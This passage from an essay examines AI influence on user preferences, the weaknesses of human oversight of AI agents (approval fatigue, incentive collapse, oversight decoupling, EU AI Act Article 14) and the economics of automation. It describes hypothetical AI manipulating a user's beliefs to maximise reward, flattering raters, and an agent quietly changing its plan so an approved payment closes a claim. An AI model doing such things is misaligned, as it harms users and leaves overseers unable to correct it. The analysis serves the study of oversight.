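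Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. In their model, θ stands for everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as goals, and it can change at every step. The chance of moving to a new state of the world and a new θ is

*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

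where *s*ₜ and θₜ describe the present and *a*ₜ is what the AI does. Because the AI's action appears in this expression, the AI can affect what the person will want next. Two versions of the same person may also score the same event differently, so the designer has to decide whose score counts.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first Bob hates this and scores it −100, but seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it +100 each time. If the AI tries to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each moment, showing him the theories earns a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. From the third step on, it does better by converting him than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that learn to recommend content by maximising clicks over time have a similar incentive.

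Bob ends up happy with his AI, so a satisfaction survey would count it as a success. The traveller who has come to love dawn flights might also give her assistant five stars, but we couldn't tell from her rating whether it had served her existing preferences or trained her to have new ones.

### Whose judgment should count

People's preferences can conflict over time even when nobody has influenced them. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier request and what she wants now.

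Giving the later self the final say has some appeal because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, because the earlier self's objections no longer count. In Bob's case, converting him would be worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate a response only after it may have flattered or misled them.

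Letting the earlier self decide has two problems, although it seems safer because an AI would apparently gain nothing by changing someone whose new opinions don't count. First, it can lock a person in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Second, it can lead the AI to change a person in pursuit of what he used to want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and keeps urging him to continue when he hates the life.

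A designer could require both selves to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, in which the AI may follow a policy only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as the result of the AI doing nothing. This rule can allow beneficial influence, such as teaching that every version of a student would welcome. But Bob's two selves disagree completely, so the rule would not let the AI act. When a standard rules out any action, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system.

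They also consider ways around the choice between selves.

| Standard | Attraction | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have developed without the AI | It leaves room for people to change in their own way. | The AI can't help people improve on that course, and it may still push the poet into a life he hates. |
| Satisfy present preferences, but never alter how they develop | It rules out influence by definition. | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing. |
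| Look only one step ahead | The AI has no reason to mount a long campaign of persuasion. | Clickbait pays off immediately, while the loss of trust comes later. |
| Treat one set of preferences as the correct one | It gives a clear answer. | Someone has to decide which set is correct, and pursuing it can still change the person. |

These small, deliberately constructed examples prove that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without agreeing on a theory of whose preferences should count.

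People may manage partly because they care how a change came about. Bob's story could be about running instead of conspiracy theories. He hates running at first and comes to love it after an AI coach gets him started. The scores could be exactly the same, yet many people would welcome this change and object to the other. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story can make the influence in their examples look desirable without altering the mathematics. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly express a person's preferences about being influenced. The traveller might be glad for the assistant to change her mind by giving her accurate information about sleep and delays, but not by hiding the evening flights.

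The company that runs the assistant could test whether it changes what people want by giving it to a random group of travellers and later comparing their preferences with those of travellers who didn't get it. If only the assistant's users came to prefer dawn flights, the assistant was probably the cause, but the comparison couldn't show whether they were better off.

Before paying for a 6 a.m. departure, the assistant could remind the traveller that in March she told it never to book one. She can confirm the booking in seconds, whether she changed her mind for her own reasons or because the assistant talked her into it. The reminder is therefore a poor safeguard unless she is also protected while she is forming her preference, for example by a rule that the assistant must always show her the evening flights.

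## Does a person in the loop stay in control?

The traveller who confirms a 6 a.m. flight is in the loop, because the assistant can't pay until she does. But if she confirms without thinking, she has little control over the booking. The same is true of an adjuster who approves an AI's payments. To have control, she needs time to look at each payment and enough knowledge of the claim to notice what is odd. She also has to be able to estimate the cost of a kitchen herself, so she can tell a good price from a bad one. Her employer has to let her refuse. She also needs a reason to look, which is hard to sustain when the last three hundred payments were fine.

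### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave those operators whatever can't be automated. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

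People are badly suited to monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over may be out of practice just when the work requires unusual skill. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as a control system becomes more advanced, and that plants where operators rarely have to step in may need to spend the most on training them.

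### Approving without looking

Coding agents are a good test of people's attention because they can ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the programming tool approve 97% of its requests to act. That doesn't prove the users are careless, since most of the actions are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

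The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse over time, because the stakes were low from the start.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, so having a person approve each command would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

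Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports how this changes with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
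| Steps at which they interrupt the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong, which would move them from being in the loop to being on it. That may be sensible, but the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

### Losing the skill to judge

Some recent evidence on fading skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. In these, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

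The doctors were experienced, so they had already learned the job. But the study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

People who start out with AI may never learn the skills needed to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which programmers must be able to do to review an AI's work. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show how the groups would compare after a year.

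### Seventeen hours per error

Suppose an AI gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the adjuster takes a minute to check each payment. She will spend 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, checking payments for every error the AI makes. If she catches only half of the errors, she will spend about 33 hours for each one she catches.

Checking may still be worthwhile. If her time costs $30 an hour, 1,000 checks cost $500. If an error costs $4,000 and she catches 80% of them, those checks prevent $3,200 in losses on average. The insurer has good reason to want her to check, but she could approve everything unread and almost never be wrong.

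Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why paying her for accuracy doesn't easily solve this. They call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose the insurer can't see whether she is really checking, so it pays her a bonus for every payment that turns out to be right. If the AI is wrong with probability *p* and she would catch a share *q* of its errors, checking raises her chance of the bonus by only *pq*. For the minute to be worth her while, the bonus has to be at least

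*c* / (*pq*)

where *c* is what a minute's effort costs her. The table uses 50 cents for *c* and 80% for *q*.

| Share of payments the AI gets wrong | What her check saves the insurer, per payment | Bonus needed for each correct payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $320 | $6.25 |
| 1% | $32 | $62.50 |
| 0.1% | $3.20 | $625 |

In the last row, 50 cents' worth of work would save the insurer $3.20. But to get her to do that work, the insurer would have to offer a $625 bonus, which it would pay on nearly every claim, including those she hadn't read.

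Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that no payment rule based only on whether the final answers are right can avoid this problem. With a fixed bonus, the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. It might grow more slowly under more elaborate rules, but it still rises without limit as AI errors become rarer.

These mathematical results assume people care only about pay and effort. A real adjuster may check because she takes pride in her work or worries about the Okafors. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when an AI rarely fails. It says a company might respond by delaying the AI, relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

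A better response is to pay for something other than the accuracy of the final answer. The insurer could pay the adjuster $625 only when she corrects a real error. That would average 50 cents for each payment she checks, but she would typically check about 1,250 payments between bonuses.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The insurer deliberately gives the adjuster a wrong price in, say, 2% of claims and pays her when she catches it. With the figures above, a bonus of $31.25 would be enough, which again averages 50 cents a payment. The AI's own error rate no longer matters, because she has a reason to look even if the AI is never wrong. Similarly, airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

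The planted errors have to look like real ones, or she will learn to catch only the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made, though an insurer with a very reliable AI may not have many. The insurer must also make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

It also helps if the adjuster knows where the AI is weak. Suppose half of its errors involve antiques, which appear in 5% of claims. If she checks only those claims, she will spend 1 hour 40 minutes for each error she finds instead of nearly 17 hours. She will also miss the other half of the errors, so the insurer has to decide whether it can accept them.

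### When the AI changes course

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong thing if she doesn't know what the AI is now trying to do. Researchers call the knowledge she needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides it into three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. In the kitchen claim, the adjuster notices the stain, realises it points to a leak above the pipe, and expects the ceiling to need work.

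A team has shared awareness when its members' understandings are similar enough at each level for them to coordinate. Theories of teamwork usually assume that these understandings will become more alike as members talk and compare what they know. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this can fail with an AI agent that revises its own plan.

Suppose the adjuster and the AI agree on Monday to pay for restoring the antique cabinets. On Tuesday the AI learns that the restorer is busy until spring, so it starts looking at replacements. On Wednesday it finds a cash settlement would be quicker and drafts an agreement that closes the claim for good. Its status page correctly shows that it has priced the cabinets, contacted the family and stayed on schedule for Friday. The adjuster approves the payment, believing it is for the restoration, and the Okafors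 can't claim more money when the ceiling falls in.

Lou and colleagues give several reasons why this is hard to catch. The agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow. An early choice can narrow the later ones, so a small misunderstanding grows. Each step also looks reasonable given the one before, so nothing prompts the person to step in. The researchers call the result "oversight decoupling", where a person shares the AI's view of the task but can't see how its decision-making has changed. The person still has the authority to stop the AI but doesn't know enough to use that authority well.

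Their paper is a theoretical commentary with no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Frequent updates wouldn't necessarily help. The adjuster could read a report every hour and still miss the change if the reports covered only what the AI had done and left out what it had stopped planning to do.

### Designs that give the reviewer a chance

**Requiring approval only for costly or irreversible acts** gives the reviewer more time for each one. If an AI takes 400 actions a day and the adjuster has one hour to review them, she can spend nine seconds on each. If only five need her approval, she has 12 minutes for each. Lou and colleagues would require fresh approval before an agent goes beyond its original task, commits resources irreversibly, or passes work to an outside system. In the kitchen claim, the agreement that closes the file would need fresh approval.

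The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would answer requests more carefully if they got fewer of them, though the experiment didn't compare a system with many requests to one with few. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where the automated check decided what to block. Users mostly chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The design also depends on sorting actions correctly. The automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

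**Plans shown before action.** A plan shows the reviewer where the work is going, which is hard to see from one command at a time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, so they evidently read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and nobody has tested whether they catch a dangerous step hidden in one. The agent also has to show the reviewer the plan again when it changes, because her approval of Monday's restoration shouldn't carry over to Wednesday's settlement.

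If the adjuster writes down her own price before she sees the AI's, the AI's price can't influence it. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who gave a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

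Recording a judgment first therefore makes people more independent without necessarily making them more accurate. It also takes as long as doing the job without AI. An insurer might require it for large or unusual claims, where an independent opinion is worth the time.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

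That suggests people should practise making judgments as well as carrying out procedures. The study didn't test a practice schedule, so it doesn't show how much practice is enough. An insurer could have adjusters price one claim in twenty without the AI, then compare their prices with the AI's. This would keep adjusters in practice and show the insurer which kinds of claims the AI gets wrong.

None of these designs gives the adjuster authority to refuse. Even if she has a "reject" button, her manager may complain whenever she uses it. If her bonus depends on how many claims she closes, each refusal also costs her money. The argument that people should stay responsible for an AI's decisions is hard to defend if their employer punishes them for exercising that responsibility.

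### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias;
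- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 adds that an organisation using any high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

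The law therefore covers most of what a reviewer needs, but it is vague about time and doesn't mention pay. It also doesn't require a company to show that its reviewers catch any particular share of errors. An insurer could train its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button, then send them a payment to review every nine seconds. It is uncertain whether a regulator would accept that as effective oversight.

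Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses that the law lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The listed uses include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims on a home policy, so the Okafors' adjuster will have to rely on her employer's own rules.

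### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much people should continue to decide. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should, citing unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. On this view, once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

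Mills linked this view to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depend on, though society would need time to adapt. But he has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if an AI would make better ones.

Rival executives took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

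On the day the Axios story appeared, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it do tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thinks this would often be desirable and save many lives, but he would consider limits on AI that builds more powerful AI, and might slow some uses to give workers time to adapt.

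Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

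Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *Being Against Handoverism*, that Amodei's denial matches what he has said publicly all along.

The executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. They all say people should keep control of society, and they all sell AI that does more work with less supervision. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks many in the industry expect people to lose that control anyway. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which states his own views, takes up an argument from a lecture he had given at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he urged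 the audience to reject this expectation, which he said people share because the loss of control seems inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

Amodei's distinction clearly separates an AI that drives a car from one that runs a country, but it is less clear when many small tasks add up. Suppose every insurer lets AI settle claims from start to finish. AI would then largely decide which families get their kitchens repaired, and officials might struggle to find out how, even though nobody had handed over the government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar fear that people will end up with "no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science.

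Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to use AI to monitor other AI so that people can stay in control. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent but says it leaves the hard part unsolved, because it would need a limit on the speed of progress that nobody knows how to set. AI monitors could save people from checking every action. But people would then depend on the monitors to tell them when to look, and would need a way to find out what the monitors had missed.

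## Does the economy need people as earners and customers?

An insurer could give its adjusters the time, training and authority to check an AI's work and still employ only a fifth as many of them. If the adjusters it lays off earn less, they spend less at other businesses. If most businesses replace their staff, every business may end up with fewer customers. Firms might then have a shared interest in keeping people employed, even if competition pushes each one to lay them off.

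Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026) presents this worry as a fictional memo from June 2028, which the firm called "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and use the savings to buy AI. The workers spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose sales, buy more AI to protect their profits and lay off more people. One imagined company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million, so it can keep buying AI even as the economy shrinks. By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

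Actual share prices fell the week the story came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first AI-related dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether firms that foresaw such a slump would hold back from replacing workers with AI. Suppose ten identical firms pay people $1 for each task, and AI can do a task for 30 cents. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. Those who lose their jobs get back 30% of their lost wages from new jobs, benefits or other sources.

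| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | What a firm saves by giving a task to AI | 70 cents |
| ℓ | Sales that all the firms together lose for each automated task | 35 cents |
| *k* | How quickly tasks get harder to automate | 1 |
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |

The displaced worker is 70 cents poorer and would have spent half of that at the ten firms, which accounts for the 35 cents in lost sales. The firm that replaced the worker keeps the whole 70-cent saving but bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 3.5 cents. The other 31.5 cents is a demand externality, a loss that one firm's layoffs cause to other firms.

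Friction stops a firm from automating everything. It starts with the easiest tasks, and each further task is harder to hand over. When *k* is 1, a firm that has automated half its tasks has to spend 50 cents fitting AI to the next one. It keeps going until this cost reaches 66.5 cents, which is its saving minus its own share of the lost sales. It therefore automates a share of its tasks equal to

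(*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*

or 66.5%. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full 35 cents of lost sales and stop at

(*s* − ℓ) / *k*

or 35%. When every firm automates a share α, each one's profit per task rises by (*s* − ℓ)α − *k*α²/2. That is about 6.1 cents at 35% but only 1.2 cents at 66.5%.

The next table shows why a firm acting alone wouldn't hold back from automating. It gives one firm's gain or loss per task, compared with a world where no firm automates.

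| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 cents | −3.8 cents |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +11.1 cents | +1.2 cents |

Each firm earns more by automating 66.5%, whatever the others do. Foreseeing the result doesn't change that, and a promise among the firms wouldn't hold because each would gain by breaking it. Workers lose as well. Their total income, including whatever replaces lost wages, falls to about 53% of its original level, compared with 76% if the firms had stopped at 35%.

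More competition makes the problem worse. A single firm would bear all the lost sales itself, so it would stop automating at 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%. With very many firms, each would automate 70%, and in this example the gain in profit would disappear.

### A tax, a basic income or wage insurance

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes to other firms. Here that is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or 31.5 cents. Each firm would then stop automating at 35%. If the government returned the revenue to the firms in equal lump sums, each would gain the full 6.1 cents per task. If it kept the money, each would end up 4.9 cents worse off than before it automated anything, so firms might well oppose the tax. The researchers would rather spend the revenue on payments and retraining for displaced workers. The government would need to measure how many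 tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad.

They reject a universal basic income as a substitute because it goes equally to people with and without jobs. If everyone receives 20 cents, a replaced worker still loses the same wage, and the firms still lose the same 35 cents in sales. The payment raises every firm's sales by a fixed amount but doesn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task, so the firms still automate 66.5%.

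Payments that go only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance, instead reduce ℓ by raising the share of lost wages that workers get back.

| Lost wages replaced | Lost sales per automated task | Share each firm automates | Share that would be best for all the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 cents | 66.5% | 35% |
| 80% | 10 cents | 69% | 60% |
| 100% | 0 | 70% | 70% |

Such payments close the gap by making automation less harmful to sales, not by slowing it, and fully replacing lost income closes the gap completely. The paper's opening claim that only an automation tax can fix the problem is therefore too strong, because by its own formulas enough wage insurance would also work. But someone would have to pay for that insurance, and the researchers warn that generous payments could weaken people's incentive to retrain. They also say they are not judging every form of basic income.

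The paper's test for each policy is whether it brings automation down to the level that maximises the firms' combined profit. A shopkeeper worried about having no customers would care more about total spending, which a basic income raises in the model. Giving workers shares in the firms raises it too. If workers received all the profits, they would have much more to spend, though the firms would still automate 63.6% of their tasks, compared with 66.5% without the policy.

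In the basic model, the ten firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and when people have less to spend, prices fall until everything sells. At 66.5% automation, the price of each unit is about 23 cents lower. The calculation of workers' income leaves out this drop in prices, so it overstates how much less they can buy. The model shows how competition could destroy profits, but it doesn't explain a slump in which factories stand idle.

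### Where the money goes

In the Citrini story, commentators call output "Ghost GDP" if it appears in the national accounts but never circulates among ordinary people. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replied that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If workers' share of national income fell from 56% to 46%, owners would receive those ten percentage points. They would spend some of that income and save the rest, and the savings could pay for investment, such as the data centres technology companies are already building.

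Albrecht's reply exposes a limit of the layoff model, which covers only one group of firms. When an owner buys dinner at a restaurant, the model counts the money as lost spending, even though the restaurant receives it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that adding other industries would make the problem look worse, because laid-off workers would buy less from those industries too. Workers would buy less, but owners would also spend and invest there.

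However, an economy can slump even though its output always equals its income. If owners save more and nobody wants to borrow the money to invest, firms can't sell everything they make. They cut production and wages until people are too poor to save so much.

Albrecht has two further reasons to doubt the spiral. The first is that as AI makes things cheaper, people can buy more of them. The second is comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain by specialising in whatever they give up least to do. If AI is 100 times better than a person at coding and 10 times better at caring for someone, then when it provides the care a person could give in an hour, it gives up the coding a person could do in 10 hours. A person providing that care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense for people to do the caring even though AI is better at both.

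That gives people something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall. The example also assumes that an AI providing care has less time to code. If a hospital could cheaply run more copies of the AI, it wouldn't need to give up any coding, and it would have little reason to pay a person more than a copy costs.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued that the cost of computing could limit automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, which could raise its price, and firms would keep people wherever computing cost more than their labour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes this argument and Citadel's stronger claim that the Citrini scenario requires labour income to collapse completely and owners to spend nothing. But a much smaller shift in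 income can cause a slump if the central bank doesn't respond.

### What a central bank could do

Fornaro and Wolf (2026) modelled such a shift in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. The workers in their model spend everything they earn. The owners like being wealthy for its own sake, so they save more of each extra dollar as they get richer. In the main example, AI raises the owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and, over time, increases what the economy can produce by 10%. The model gives very different long-run results for two central banks.

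| What the central bank does | Output | Workers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the interest rate, after inflation, where it was | −7% | −12% |
| Adjusts the rate to keep everyone employed | +10% | +4.5% |

If the interest rate is fixed, workers buy less, firms expect weak sales, and firms invest less than the new technology would justify. Like the ten firms in the layoff model, each firm automates to raise its own profit and ignores the sales that other firms lose as a result. But a lower interest rate encourages owners to spend and firms to invest. The same improvement in AI can then lead to a boom in which workers get a smaller share of a larger total and are still better off.

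A central bank could struggle to achieve this. Early on, automation reduces the demand for workers, so keeping everyone employed may require lower wages after inflation. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. The bank may then have to choose between inflation and unemployment, even though productivity is growing quickly. Workers' spending also falls at first, before the new investment has paid off. Later, once firms' burst of investment ends, the bank may need to cut its rate below zero to keep people employed, and if it can't, the slump happens anyway.

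Fornaro and Wolf therefore want governments to subsidise employment or cut taxes on wages. Either would lower the cost of hiring and give workers more to spend. An automation tax also makes people cheaper relative to AI, but it is meant to slow automation. The subsidy in this model is too small to do that, and it keeps people employed and spending while automation goes ahead.

The two economists stress that they aren't predicting a slump, and they call their figures highly speculative. The result also depends heavily on how much the owners want to save. If AI led people to expect much faster growth, owners might spend and invest enough to avoid the problem.

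### How output could fall

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas looks for the conditions under which better technology would shrink an economy. His example is an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who eat only fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all harvest coconuts instead, and they may be better off because fish is cheaper. When machines take over the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing, and the owners want only 200 of the 10,000 items the machines could produce each day.

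Imas then works through a simple model in which people spend a fixed amount whatever they earn, plus a share of each extra dollar of income. Output equals the fixed amount divided by one minus that share. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60% of income, average spending is 62 cents of each extra dollar. With fixed spending of 38, output is 38 / 0.38 = 100.

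Suppose AI then cuts workers' share of income to 5%, and the average amount spent from each dollar of income falls to 23.5 cents. Lower prices raise fixed spending only slightly, from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 40 / 0.765, or about 52, which is nearly 48% less than before, even though the economy could now produce more.

Imas thinks workers' share would probably have to fall a long way before output fell, but in his formula, how far depends on how much more people buy when prices drop.

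| Rise in fixed spending as prices fall | Output falls if workers' share of income drops below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 57% |
| 25% | 46% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |

If people buy hardly any more when goods are cheap, a drop from 60% to just under 57% is enough. Imas expects people to keep finding new things to want, as they did with air conditioning and foreign travel. If he is right, the lower rows of the table are more realistic.

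The calculation also leaves out investment. When Imas adds it, a slump still happens if interest rates can't fall far enough for firms to invest all the savings, the limit Fornaro and Wolf identify. In his example, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15% of output to more than half. He concludes that AI could slow growth by weakening demand but probably won't make output fall, because governments would respond and people would find new things to buy.

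An economy can also shrink because people save too little. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for machines and buildings. As software replaces workers, wages fall, so the next generation saves less and there is less money for machines and buildings. In one simulation, national income rose 7.8% and then dropped to 4.2% below its starting level. When people saved a much larger share of their wages, the same technology left them permanently better off.

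Imas's preferred remedy for either problem is to spread ownership. A national investment fund could own shares on behalf of everyone and pay dividends, as Alaska's Permanent Fund does with the state's oil wealth. Families would have money to spend and a stake in the investments that replaced their wages. He would stop people from selling their stakes, because those who were desperate or cheated could otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital.

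### Machines as customers

The Citrini story points out that machines spend nothing on the things people buy for pleasure. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, argues that AI able to found companies, do research and operate robots without help would be more like a new population than a new kind of machine. Such AI would need chips, electricity and robots, and it could build more AI to take up new opportunities. Byrnes compares this to how the human population grew from a few thousand to eight billion by working, trading and having children.

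In a discussion below the post, a reader objected that AI doesn't consume anything for its own sake. Byrnes answered that an economy wouldn't collapse if people put their money into rockets instead of films and fast cars, and that an AI working toward a cure for cancer or a quantum computer would likewise have plenty to buy. The reader replied that it matters whether anyone expects a return, because investors would panic if every large company suddenly announced that it was spending all its money on rockets.

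That objection applies to companies whose owners want profits they can spend, but not to AI that controls resources and pursues its own projects. Byrnes is therefore right that an economy could in principle grow without human customers. But people might get nothing from that growth. Byrnes himself is very pessimistic, because AI more capable than people might take people's property instead of trading with them.

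### What people lose besides wages

Even if a government fund paid everyone enough to live well and total spending never fell, people would still lose any influence that had depended on their work.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that when AI makes a worker more productive, the employer still needs the worker, who can demand a share of the gains. When AI replaces the worker, he argued, the technology's owner no longer has to bargain, and the worker may come to depend on the owner's generosity or on the government. Brynjolfsson called this a trap because people without economic power may also lack the political power to change their situation.

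He also argued that copying human abilities is too modest a goal. If someone in ancient Greece had built machines to do all the work of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics, but no vaccines. Much of the benefit of technology comes from doing things that nobody could do before. That is a good reason to build AI with new abilities, but not necessarily to keep a person working beside it, since an AI might discover a vaccine by itself.

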